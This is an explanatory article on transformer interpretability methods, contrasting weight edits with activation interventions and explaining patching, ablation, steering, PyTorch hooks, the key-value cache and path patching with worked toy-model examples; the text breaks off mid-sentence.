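# Editing Weights and Editing Activations in Transformers: Where Patching, Steering and Ablation Act

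## Weights, activations and the residual stream

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a score for every token that could come next. It computes these scores using its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training, stored in a file, and the same for every text. Along the way it produces activations, which are intermediate results specific to the text it is processing, and then discards them.

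Researchers change what a trained model does, or find out how it does it, by editing its weights before a run or overwriting its activations during one. To see what a behaviour depends on, they copy an activation from one run into another (patching) or replace it with an uninformative value (ablation). To push behaviour in one direction, they add a fixed vector to the activations (steering). They also edit single weight matrices, for instance to change the model's answer to a factual question. How these operations relate to one another depends on where in the network each of them acts.

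### What the model stores and what it computes

The file holds an embedding matrix, with one column of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and an unembedding matrix, which turns a final vector of $d$ numbers into scores (logits) for the next token. A stack of blocks sits between the two matrices, and GPT-3 has 96 of them. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

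The attention part has several heads that run in parallel, each with query, key, value and output matrices. The MLP in its simplest form has an input matrix and an output matrix with a nonlinear function between them. Many recent models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, use a gated version with two input matrices. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes this version as $W_d(\phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h)$. The model multiplies $\phi(W_g h)$ and $W_u h$ entry by entry, then applies the output matrix $W_d$. The rest of the file is small by comparison and consists of biases, which are constant vectors that some of these steps add, and normalization gains, which are one multiplier per coordinate.

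Everything else exists only during a run. This includes the vector the model keeps for each token position, the queries, keys and values, the values of the MLP's hidden neurons, and the logits. It also includes the attention pattern, the numbers that set how much each position draws on each earlier one. People often call these numbers "attention weights", which is misleading because they depend on the text and are therefore activations. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, avoid this confusion by labelling every quantity in their notation as either a parameter or an activation.

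### The forward pass as a running sum

The vector that the model keeps for each position is the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every attention part and every MLP adds its output to it. In the now usual "pre-normalization" design, block $l$ performs two additions:

$$m_l = x_l + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{LN}(x_l))$$

$$x_{l+1} = m_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{LN}(m_l))$$

Here $x_l$ is the stream on entering the block and $m_l$ is the stream halfway through. LN is layer normalization, $\mathrm{LN}(v)=\gamma\odot\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$, which subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by the stored gains $\gamma$ and adds the stored bias $\beta$. Only the copy of the stream that goes into the attention part or the MLP passes through LN. The stream itself changes only when their outputs are added to it.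 A final normalization comes before the unembedding.

Write $z_j$ for the normalized stream at position $j$. At position $i$ the attention part then adds

$$\sum_{n} W_O^{(n)} \sum_{j\le i} \alpha^{(n)}_{ij}\, W_V^{(n)} z_j ,$$

where $n$ runs over the heads and $\alpha^{(n)}_{ij}$ is the attention pattern, a softmax over the scaled dot products of the query at $i$ with the keys at $j$. The MLP adds $W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}} z_i + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$. Textbooks usually stack the results of all heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one slice per head gives exactly the same numbers as a sum, so each head counts as a component with its own output, which an experimenter can change alone.

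Unrolling the additions over $L$ blocks gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l\big),$$

the embedding plus everything that any component has added so far. Elhage and colleagues describe the traffic as reading and writing: a component reads by multiplying the stream by a matrix, and writes by adding the product of another matrix to it. The stored matrices sort themselves accordingly.

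| Stored matrix | Shape | Relation to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding $W_E$ | $d \times$ vocabulary | writes the starting vector |
| Query, key and value $W_Q, W_K, W_V$ | $d_{\text{head}} \times d$ | read |
| Attention output $W_O$ | $d \times d_{\text{head}}$ | writes |
| MLP input $W_{\text{in}}$ (or $W_g, W_u$) | $d_{\text{mlp}} \times d$ | reads |
| MLP output $W_{\text{out}}$ (or $W_d$) | $d \times d_{\text{mlp}}$ | writes |
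| Unembedding $W_U$ | vocabulary $\times\, d$ | reads the final vector |

The two groups can be told apart by shape, since a matrix that writes to the residual stream has $d$ rows and a matrix that reads from it has $d$ columns. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) restricts its weight edits to matrices that write, namely the attention output and MLP output matrices, because their outputs lie in the same space as the vectors that other researchers add to the stream.

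The residual stream is a sum, so a component reads only the total, with no record of what each earlier component contributed. How strongly a later MLP picks up what an earlier one wrote depends on the product $W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}}W_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}$, even with many blocks in between. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. Whatever a component writes stays in the stream until another component writes its negative, and they report hints that some heads and neurons do this. Single coordinates of the stream have no special status, because rotating the whole space and every matrix that reads from or writes to it would give the same model. It therefore makes more sense to interpret directions in the stream than individual coordinates.

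Normalization complicates this slightly. Elhage and colleagues show that subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gains and adding the bias are fixed operations that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. Division by $\sigma$ cannot be folded in, because $\sigma$ depends on the vector being normalized. A read is therefore linear only up to a factor that varies from token to token. Adding a large vector to the stream will usually raise $\sigma$, which shrinks the contribution of everything else in the stream to every later component's read.

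### Where the simple picture needs a caveat

The original transformer normalized after each addition, $\mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))$, so its residual stream is rescaled at every step and is not a plain sum. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed why designers moved away from this. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-normalization model trained with the Adam optimizer reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of about 34 when training began with a warm-up phase of small steps, but 8.45 without it. Pre-normalization models did comparably well with no warm-up. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-normalization as the current standard.

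When only a component's input is normalized, the stream can grow exponentially with depth, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes. *Peri-LN* (2025) links this danger to the uninterrupted "highway" that the stream forms when a component's output is large. Both papers address the problem by normalizing each component's output as well as its input, which gives $x + \mathrm{LN}(f(\mathrm{LN}(x)))$. Each component still adds to the stream, but its output is normalized first, so a change to the output matrix no longer reaches the stream at its original size.

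Some models of 2026 depart further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the stream into several parallel ones, which form the rows of a matrix $X$, and updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l).$$

$A_l$ combines the streams into the single vector that the layer $F_l$ takes as input, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output back over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. All three depend in part on the input. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a modified version with four streams. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) starts from a different design, in which each layer takes a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of the fixed sum.

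In such models, "the residual stream at layer 20" no longer refers to a single vector. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, observe that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set two streams at a time to zero, and then restored one of the pair. With streams 0 and 1 both at zero, restoring stream 0 undid about 84 per cent of the shift in the model's predictions, averaged over layers, while restoring stream 1 undid about 59 per cent. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that the choice of stream can matter. Most work on patching, steering and editing still uses models with the plain pre-normalization sum.

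### A model small enough to run by hand

Take a transformer with one token, no normalization and a stream of just two numbers. It has two components, A and B.

Component A stands in for an attention head. With a single token the attention pattern has only one entry, which equals 1, so the head reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix $W_OW_V$. Call that matrix $W_A$ and let it swap the two coordinates:

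$$W_A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x_1 = x_0 + W_A x_0 .$$

Component B stands in for an MLP with one neuron. It reads the second coordinate, applies a ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero), and adds the result to the first coordinate:

$$x_2 = x_1 + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}x_1\big).$$

The output is the first coordinate of $x_2$. One prompt starts the stream at $(2,1)$ and another starts it at $(0,1)$.

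| Step | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Start, $x_0$ | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A writes | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Stream after A, $x_1$ | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| B writes | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Stream after B, $x_2$ | (6, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Output | 6 | 2 |

Because the stream is a sum, each output can be split by origin. On the first prompt, the output of 6 consists of 2 from the starting vector, 1 from A and 3 from B. B's 3 can be split again, because B read a second coordinate to which the starting vector had contributed 1 and A had contributed 2. A therefore accounts for 3 of the 6 units, 1 directly and 2 through B. On the second prompt, the output of 2 consists of 0 from the starting vector, 1 from A and 1 from B, and everything B read came from the starting vector. A therefore has an indirect effect on the first prompt but not on the second, even though the weights are the same.

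The ReLU changes nothing in either run because its input is positive both times. An intervention that pushed the second coordinate below zero would make B output zero, and the split into contributions would fail.

### Two kinds of intervention

A weight edit replaces a stored matrix before the model runs:

$$W \;\to\; W + \Delta W .$$

An activation intervention replaces a computed vector while the model runs, and leaves the stored parameters as they were:

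$$h \;\to\; f(h).$$

The vector $h$ can be the stream at some layer, or the input or output of a component, at one token position or at all of them. Each such point is called a site, and code that reads or changes the vector there is called a hook. Adila and colleagues make the same distinction for small learned changes. Steering changes $h$ to $h+\delta h$, where $\delta h$ may depend on $h$, while fine-tuning changes $W$ to $W+\delta W$, where $\delta W$ is constant after training.

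Suppose we change the upper right entry of $W_A$ in the toy model from 1 to 2. On the first prompt, A now writes $(2,2)$, the stream becomes $(4,3)$, and the output rises from 6 to 7. The edit also raises the output on the second prompt from 2 to 3. If we instead leave $W_A$ unchanged and add $(1,0)$ to the stream after A during the first run only, the output on the first prompt is again 7, but the second prompt, run later without the intervention, still gives 2.

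If the experimenter makes that addition on every run, the two changes agree on both prompts but can differ on others. The weight edit adds $\Delta W$ times A's input, so its size varies with the input, while the activation intervention always adds $(1,0)$. On a third prompt, which starts at $(0,3)$, the unmodified model gives 6, the edited weights give 9 and the fixed addition gives 7. For some choices of $f$, a fixed weight edit does give the same outputs as the intervention on every input (an equivalent weight edit), but agreement on a few prompts does not establish this.

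Some researchers intervene on activations, others edit weights, and a third group treats the two as one family of methods. Sun and colleagues take the second approach when they turn steering vectors into permanent edits of individual heads and neurons. Taking the third, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both fine-tuning and steering as $(W+m_1\Delta W)h+(b+m_2\Delta b)$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ set the strength. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) offers a single theory for steering with vectors and editing with matrices. Researchers disagree about whether a successful activation intervention reveals what the model computes on its own or only how it responds to interference, and whether finding the site a behaviour depends on shows which weights to edit. They also disagree about which kind of intervention changes behaviour more reliably and with less damage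 to everything else, and how much it matters that a weight edit stays in the file while an activation intervention ends with the run.

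## The case for intervening on activations: hooks and where they attach

Supporters of activation interventions point out that activations, unlike weights, hold what the model has computed about one particular text. If a researcher changes one activation during a run and the output changes, the output on that prompt depended on that activation. The intervention leaves the weights unchanged, so the model runs as normal the next time it is used without the intervention.

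### From causal tests to control

Causal mediation analysis turns this into a measurement. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a request to answer "What is time?" in prose and the same request for verse. They run the model on the prose prompt but give one attention head the output it has on the verse prompt. They then score the head by

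$$\log \pi(r_{\text{verse}}\mid p_{\text{prose}}, z\leftarrow z_{\text{verse}})-\log \pi(r_{\text{prose}}\mid p_{\text{prose}}, z\leftarrow z_{\text{verse}}),$$

where $z$ is the head's output and $\pi$ gives the probability of a whole response. A high score means that the head carries much of the effect of asking for verse, which makes it a mediator of that effect. The formula leaves out the same difference in an unmodified run, but that number is identical for every head and cannot alter the ranking.

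The ranking also helped them choose where to steer. They tested three models of 10.7 to 14 billion parameters, with 50 prompt pairs per task. When they steered Qwen-14B towards refusing requests by adding a fixed vector, the heads picked by patching gave an average success rate of 0.46. Heads picked at random gave 0.25, and heads picked by linear probes (classifiers that look for a correlation between a head's output and the behaviour) gave 0.20. Ranking heads by the effect of zeroing their output, which needs no second prompt, gave 0.27. Patching did best overall, but in the verse task on the same model, with a steering method that overwrites head outputs with an average, the probes reached 0.45 and patching only 0.20.

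Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is more directly about control. *FedReFT* (2025) describes it as a combination of reading a model's representations and controlling them. A researcher finds a direction in the activations that tracks a concept such as honesty, then pushes the activations along it. The argument is that if such a direction also changes the matching behaviour, one can adjust that behaviour without retraining the model.

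*ReFT* (2024), which introduced representation fine-tuning, applies the argument to training. Earlier experiments had found that representations encode a great deal of meaning, so editing them might work better than updating weights. Its main method, LoReFT, freezes the model and learns to overwrite the part of the stream that lies in a small subspace, at chosen layers and positions. It trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, the standard method of learning small additions to weight matrices, and scored higher on commonsense reasoning. A low parameter count does not by itself show that representations are the better place to intervene.

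Another argument for activation interventions is that they can act directly on the residual stream. *ReFT* notes that LoRA cannot, because the stream has no weights. LoRA can change the attention output matrix, which writes to the stream, but the changed matrix then applies at every token position and on every prompt. An activation intervention can be limited to a single position in one prompt, such as the fifth token.

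### How a hook works

In PyTorch, the software library that runs most open models, a model is a tree of modules. The model contains blocks, a block contains an attention module and an MLP module, and these contain modules for single matrices. Each module has a function named `forward` that does its computation. When a program calls a module, PyTorch does three things that matter here:

1. It passes the module's input to any pre-hooks. If a pre-hook returns a value, that value replaces the input.
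2. It runs `forward` on the input, original or replaced.
3. It passes the input and the output to any forward hooks. If a forward hook returns a value, that value replaces the output, and the rest of the model computes with it.

A hook that returns nothing leaves the run unchanged, so the same mechanism serves for recording. Attaching a hook gives the programmer a handle, and calling `remove()` on the handle detaches the hook. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* and PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_pre_hook* covers versions that attach to every module at once, and recommends these only for debugging and profiling. To change one site, a researcher registers the hook on one module, as in this sketch:

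```
saved = {}
def record(module, inputs, output):
    saved["A"] = output.clone()      # returns nothing: run unchanged
def replace(module, inputs, output):
    return saved["A"]                # becomes the module's output

handle = model.A.register_forward_hook(record)
model(donor_prompt)
handle.remove()
handle = model.A.register_forward_hook(replace)
result = model(recipient_prompt)
handle.remove()
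```

In the toy model from the first section, let the first prompt be the donor and the second the recipient. On the first prompt, A writes $(1,2)$, and the first hook saves it. On the second prompt, the second hook replaces A's output, $(1,0)$, with the saved $(1,2)$. The stream after A becomes $(1,3)$, B reads 3 and adds 3, and the output is 4 instead of 2.

With real models, the two prompts must have the same number of tokens, or the code must pick out matching positions. Attention modules often return a tuple, so the hook must then replace the right entry and return the whole tuple. By default, a hook receives only the module's positional arguments, not those passed by name. Overwriting values in place is riskier than returning a new tensor, because the tensor that enters a block's first normalization is usually the same object that the block later adds back as the stream. A pre-hook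 that alters this tensor in place therefore changes the stream as well as the input to attention.

### What the libraries expose

A plain PyTorch hook can access only a module's inputs and outputs. According to the documentation of graphpatch, a smaller patching library, reaching any value in between requires rewriting the model's code. For example, if an attention module computes its pattern inside one function, an ordinary hook can't access that pattern.

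TransformerLens gets around this by placing identity modules at named sites in the model. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* calls each of these a "HookPoint", which passes its input on unchanged unless someone attaches a hook to it. `run_with_cache` returns the activations at all named sites, and `run_with_hooks` attaches hooks for a single run and then removes them. Hooks that a user adds by hand stay attached until the user removes them, so forgotten hooks silently affect later runs.

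Earlier versions of TransformerLens reimplemented each supported model. According to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), the new version instead wraps the original implementation from Hugging Face, the main repository of open models, and supports 48 architectures. Old site names still work as aliases for the new ones.

nnsight lets researchers read and edit activations without writing hook functions. Inside a `with model.trace(...)` block, they read a module's `.output` or assign a new value to it, and the library applies the change when execution reaches that module. nnsight's current documentation also describes `.source`, which reaches operations inside a module's `forward`, so graphpatch's description of nnsight as limited to module inputs and outputs is out of date. The same code can run on NDIF, a remote service for models too large for the researcher's machine.

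In pyvene, the user describes an intervention as data that can be saved and reloaded. The description specifies the layer, the component, the kind of change and the token positions. One example in Wu (2024), *Introduction to pyvene*, takes three entries of the first MLP's output at "Italy" in "The capital of Italy is" and inserts them at "Spain" in the matching sentence. The library can also intervene on single heads or on a subspace learned by training.

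Plain PyTorch is enough to change the output of a whole block or MLP. The libraries are worth using when the site lies inside a module, when an experiment covers hundreds of sites, or when it has to run across multiple generation steps.

### The sites in one block

*ReFT* defines an intervention by a function, a set of token positions and a layer. The change takes effect just after the layer computes its output. The exact point within a layer also matters. The table goes through one pre-normalization block in order, for a change at a single position.

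| Site | A change here can affect | It cannot affect |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before the block | both parts of this block, all later blocks, and the final scores directly | anything in earlier blocks |
| After normalization (attention's input) | this position's queries, keys and values in this block | the stream itself, which bypasses the attention part |
| Query | how this position divides its attention in one head | how other positions divide theirs, or what any position supplies |
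| Key | how strongly this position and later ones attend to this one | what they receive for a given amount of attention |
| Value | what this position and later ones receive from this one | how much attention they give it |
| Attention pattern | the proportions in which one head mixes the values | the values themselves, so the head can add only mixtures of them |
| Per-head output | what one head adds to the stream here | the block's other heads, which run in parallel |
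| Attention output | what all the heads together add here | what earlier components have already added |
| Stream between attention and MLP | this block's MLP and everything later | this block's attention part |
| MLP hidden units | how much of its own fixed vector each unit adds | the direction of that vector, which is a column of $W_{\text{out}}$ |
| MLP output | what the MLP adds here | the block's attention part, or what earlier components have added |
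| Stream after the block | all later blocks and the final scores | anything inside this block |

The MLP has its own normalized input, and editing that input doesn't directly change the residual stream either. In many current models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, so changing a key or value affects all of those heads.

Adding the same vector at different sites of the toy model shows how much the choice matters. The first prompt normally gives 6.

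- Adding $(1,1)$ to the stream before A gives 10. The vector adds 1 directly and 1 through A, and B adds another 2 because the vector and A's extra output both raise what it reads.
- Adding it to A's output gives 8, with 1 unit arriving directly and 1 through B.
- Adding it only to B's input gives 7, because the stream itself does not change and B adds one more unit than before.
- Adding it to B's output also gives 7, this time directly.

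Adding a vector to the attention output is the same as adding it to the stream between attention and MLP, because the model next adds the attention output to the stream. Replacing the attention output, however, can give a different result from replacing the stream. When the code above replaced A's output on the second prompt, the output was 4. Replacing the whole stream after A with the donor's $(3,3)$ gives 6, the donor's own output, because nothing of the recipient is left. In a prompt with many tokens, replacing the stream at one position would leave the recipient's values at the others.

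The attention output and the residual stream after attention are different vectors of the same shape and are easy to confuse, so it helps to check which one a library returns. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the name `attn.hook_out` for both. Subtracting the stream before the block from the stream between attention and MLP should give the attention output, which can then be compared with the hook's value.

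Unlike the other sites, the attention pattern has rows that must each sum to 1. An example in *Advanced Features*, from the documentation of nnterp, a library built on nnsight, sets all attention to the first token to zero and then divides each row by its new sum. Without the division, the edit would also shrink each head's output. An edit of this kind has to skip the first token's row, because that token can attend only to itself, so its row would become all zeros and the division would fail.

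The introductory guide *Implementing activation steering* says that steering can take place at almost any layer or module, but that people often do it in the residual stream at a hidden layer. A change there can affect every later component, which suits a researcher who wants a broad effect. Finding out which component matters requires a narrower site, such as one head's output.

### Token positions and the key-value cache

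In a model that generates text from left to right, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A change at one position can therefore affect only that position and later ones. It reaches later positions only through keys and values, so a change to the MLP output in block 10 reaches them in block 11 at the earliest. A change after the last block affects only the next-token scores at its own position.

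The right position for an intervention depends on its purpose. To test whether the model uses a country's name, a researcher patches at that name. To change the next token directly, a researcher intervenes at the last position of the prompt, where the model computes the scores for that token. *ReFT* intervenes on a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the extra computation does not grow with the prompt's length. It treats both numbers as settings to tune. Some steering methods add their vector at fixed positions in the prompt, and others add it at every position after the prompt.

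The key-value cache complicates hooking during generation. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores the keys and values of every position in every block. It then produces one token at a time, and each new pass computes activations only for the newest token and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache.

Suppose a hook adds a vector to the stream after block 10 at the fifth token, and the researcher removes the hook once the model has processed the prompt. The altered stream no longer exists, but block 11 and all later blocks computed the fifth token's keys and values from it, and these are still in the cache. The later tokens of the prompt attended to the fifth token in block 11, so their keys and values also differ from block 12 onwards. Every token the model generates can attend to these altered entries. Removing the hook restores the ordinary model for the next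 prompt, but the change still affects the current generation unless the researcher also discards the cache.

Without a cache, the model would process the whole text again for each new token. A hook that ran only on the first pass would then affect later tokens only through the first generated token, which becomes part of the text. So the same script can give different results with caching on and off.

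After the first pass of generation, a hook that stays attached receives only one position at a time, so code that indexes the fifth position will fail, and code that edits the last position will act on every new token. An ordinary PyTorch hook does not track the current step. Wu describes this as a problem for recurrent networks, which call the same module at every time step, and explains that pyvene's hooks keep track of the step. In nnsight, a researcher can loop over the generation steps and intervene at chosen ones.

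### When a library folds normalization into the weights

The same site name can refer to different numbers depending on how a library loads the model. The gains $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ belong to the part of layer normalization that one can fold into a neighbouring matrix. Write $n$ for the vector just before the model applies them. The matrix that reads the result computes

$$W(\gamma\odot n+\beta)=\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,n+W\beta .$$

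A library can therefore store $W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ as the new matrix, add $W\beta$ to the matrix's bias, and drop $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the normalization. The model's outputs stay the same, but the site after normalization now holds $n$ instead of $\gamma\odot n+\beta$. A vector $s$ found in the unfolded model must be divided entry by entry by $\gamma$ to have the same effect in the folded one. If $\gamma$ is 2 on one coordinate, adding 1 there has twice the effect in the folded model as in the unfolded one.

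The older TransformerLens loader folded normalization by default and centred the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that each written vector had a mean of zero. Centring does not change the effect of a vector added to the stream, because the next normalization subtracts the mean, but it can change the lengths and angles that researchers measure there. According to its migration guide, TransformerLens 3 keeps the original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. A vector saved with the old loader may therefore be in the wrong coordinates when someone reruns the experiment with the new one.

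Tuned Lens, a tool that turns the residual stream at intermediate layers into next-token predictions, applies the final normalization itself. Its tutorial loads GPT-2 with folding switched off because an unembedding matrix with the normalization's gains folded in would apply them a second time.

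## Patching, ablation and steering as operations on the residual stream

A hook can put any vector at a site, and patching, ablation and steering differ in which vector the researcher chooses. Steering adds a vector to the stream. Patching and ablation replace something, which looks like a different operation, but in a model whose stream is a plain sum it is also an addition. Suppose a component was about to write $a$ to the stream $x$ and a hook substitutes $a'$. The stream becomes

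$$x + a' = (x + a) + (a' - a),$$

which is what would have resulted from leaving the component alone and adding $a'-a$ just after it. The equality is exact, because a component affects the rest of the run only through what it writes. It also covers hooks inside a component. Changing a query or a hidden MLP unit changes the component's output from some $a$ to some $a'$, and changing a key or a value can do this at several positions at once. Replacing the whole stream $h$ with $h'$ adds $h'-h$.

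### One formula for all three

The comparison becomes sharper along a single direction. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 and let $p = v\cdot h$ be the projection of an activation $h$ on it. An intervention that changes only the part of $h$ along $v$ produces

$$h + c\,v$$

for some number $c$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write patching along one direction in this form, with $c$ equal to the donor's projection minus the recipient's. Ablation and steering use other values of $c$.

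| Method | $c$ | Source of the new value | Dependence on the input | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | $p_{\text{donor}} - p$ | the same site in a run on a chosen donor prompt | $c$ depends on both prompts | Does the output depend on how these two prompts differ here? |
| Zero ablation | $-p$ | none, the projection becomes 0 | $c$ varies with the input, the new projection does not | Does the output depend on anything along $v$ here? |
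| Mean ablation | $p_{\text{mean}} - p$ | an average over a set of prompts | $c$ varies with the input, the new projection does not | Does the output depend on how this input differs from the average? |
| Steering | a constant | a vector that the researcher computed or trained beforehand | $c$ is the same for every input, the new projection is not | What does a push along $v$ do to the output? |

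Zero ablation along one direction is the same as directional ablation. Resample ablation is a form of patching that replaces an activation with its value from another input, chosen at random.

If two inputs have projections of 3 and 1 onto $v$, mean ablation sets both to 2, so later components can no longer tell the inputs apart along $v$. Steering with $c=2$ gives 5 and 3, which keeps the difference. Ablation therefore removes information that steering preserves, at least until a later nonlinearity flattens the difference. How $c$ depends on the input also determines which of these interventions have an equivalent weight edit.

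In the toy model, the first prompt starts the stream at $(2,1)$, component A writes $(1,2)$, and the output is 6. The second prompt starts the stream at $(0,1)$, A writes $(1,0)$, and the output is 2. Each row below is a run on the first prompt.

| Intervention | Vector added after A | Stream after A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Patch A's output from the second prompt | (0, −2) | (3, 1) | 4 |
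| Zero-ablate A | (−1, −2) | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Mean-ablate A over the two prompts | (0, −1) | (3, 2) | 5 |
| Steer by (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (3, 5) | 8 |
| Patch the whole stream from the second prompt | (−2, −2) | (1, 1) | 2 |

Patching A moves the output from 6 to 4, halfway to the donor's 2. The other half of the difference comes from the starting vectors, whose first coordinates are 2 and 0, because patching A does not change them. Patching the whole stream gives the donor's output of 2, just as the same patch in the other direction gave 6 in the previous section. This kind of patch is informative only in a longer prompt, where the recipient's other positions are left unpatched.

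Three of these additions are along $v=(0,1)$, and for them the output is $3+\mathrm{ReLU}(3+c)$, which is 4 for $c=-2$, 5 for $c=-1$ and 8 for $c=2$. Below $c=-3$ the ReLU term is 0, so the output stays at 3.

The steering vector $(0,2)$ is the difference between what A writes on the two prompts. Adding it on the second prompt makes A's contribution equal to what A writes on the first, so the output is 4, the same as when the hook in the previous section patched A's output from the first prompt into the second. Adding it on the first prompt, where A's contribution already includes the difference, gives 8, which neither prompt produces by itself. The same steering vector can therefore act as a patch on one input and push the output outside its usual range on another.

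### Choosing the prompts and the direction of a patch

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) contrast a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", with a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". They copy one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and compare the result with an unpatched corrupted run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

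Patching can find only what differs between the prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what an experiment can test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives several donor prompts for "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same words in Italian would locate where the model keeps the language of the text, and patching from "The Louvre is in" would locate where it handles the landmark. None of these patches would find a component that supplies "the answer is a place", because that is true of every prompt.

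The patch can go in either direction. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests. Suppose a component C is active only if both A and B are. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring A alone does nothing while B is still corrupted, so denoising finds neither. If C needs only one of them, denoising finds both because restoring either is enough, and noising finds neither because corrupting one leaves the other working.

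When denoising restores a late component to its clean value, that value already reflects everything the clean run computed before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using an early attention head to copy "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, although the head and both words matter too. Noising finds all of them, but a researcher who used only denoising here would report just the neuron.

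### Components, subspaces and paths

A patch can cover the whole stream at one position, the output of one MLP or head, or part of such an output. To patch a subspace $U$, the code keeps everything outside it from the recipient:

$$h \;\to\; h + P_U\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h),$$

where $P_U$ projects onto $U$. With one dimension this is the patching row of the table. Subspaces are attractive because models seem to represent many features as directions that do not line up with single components or neurons. They are also riskier, since, as Makelov and colleagues show, a subspace patch can change the output by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

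All these patches let the change reach every later component. Path patching limits it to chosen routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the milk to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. To measure how a sender head affects chosen receivers, the procedure goes as follows:

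1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new one, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the new prompt. Hold all other heads at their original values, but let the MLPs and the normalizations recompute. Record what the receivers would have received.
3. Run it on the original prompt once more, with only the receivers set to the recorded values, and compare the outputs.

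The toy model has two routes from A to the output, one direct and one through B. If we patch only the route through B, again from the second prompt into the first, B reads 1 and writes $(1,0)$, while the stream keeps A's original $(1,2)$, and the output is 4. If we patch only the direct route and hold B's output at $(3,0)$, the stream ends at $(6,1)$ and the output stays at 6. The whole effect of patching A therefore runs through B. An ordinary patch on B's output also gives 4, so a researcher who patched A and B separately and added the effects would count the same two-unit drop twice.

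The researcher's choice of what to freeze determines what counts as the direct route. B stands in for an MLP, and *Interpretability in the Wild* recomputes MLPs, so its procedure would include B's response in A's direct effect and give 4, where the stricter version gives 6. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes the choice explicit by defining a path patch with three sets of variables: senders, receivers and frozen variables, though the frozen set may be empty. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any collection of paths. It duplicates the shared parts of the computation until every path has its own copy of the input, which the researcher can replace separately. For a single reference input, the result equals what the computer scientist Judea Pearl called a path-specific effect.

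The effect of one connection can serve as a score for an automatic search. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, writes it as

$$s_{ij} = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x)\ \text{with the signal from } i \text{ to } j \text{ replaced}\big),$$

where $M$ is the chosen measure of performance. ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, starts at the output and works backwards. It removes every connection whose score is smaller in size than a threshold, and what remains is the proposed circuit, the set of components and connections responsible for a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a similar order for work by hand, but from coarse to fine: the whole stream, then components, then paths.

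### Measuring the effect

In the IOI task, the logit difference is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Write $u_r$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that scores token $r$, and ignore constant biases. The metric is then

$$\mathrm{LD} = (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})\cdot \mathrm{LN}(x_L),$$

which is a projection of the final stream on one direction, up to normalization. Contributions to the stream therefore add up in this metric almost as they do in the stream. A head that raises the scores of all names equally has no effect on it, which is useful if the question is how the model chooses between the names.

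Researchers often divide by the distance between the two unmodified runs:

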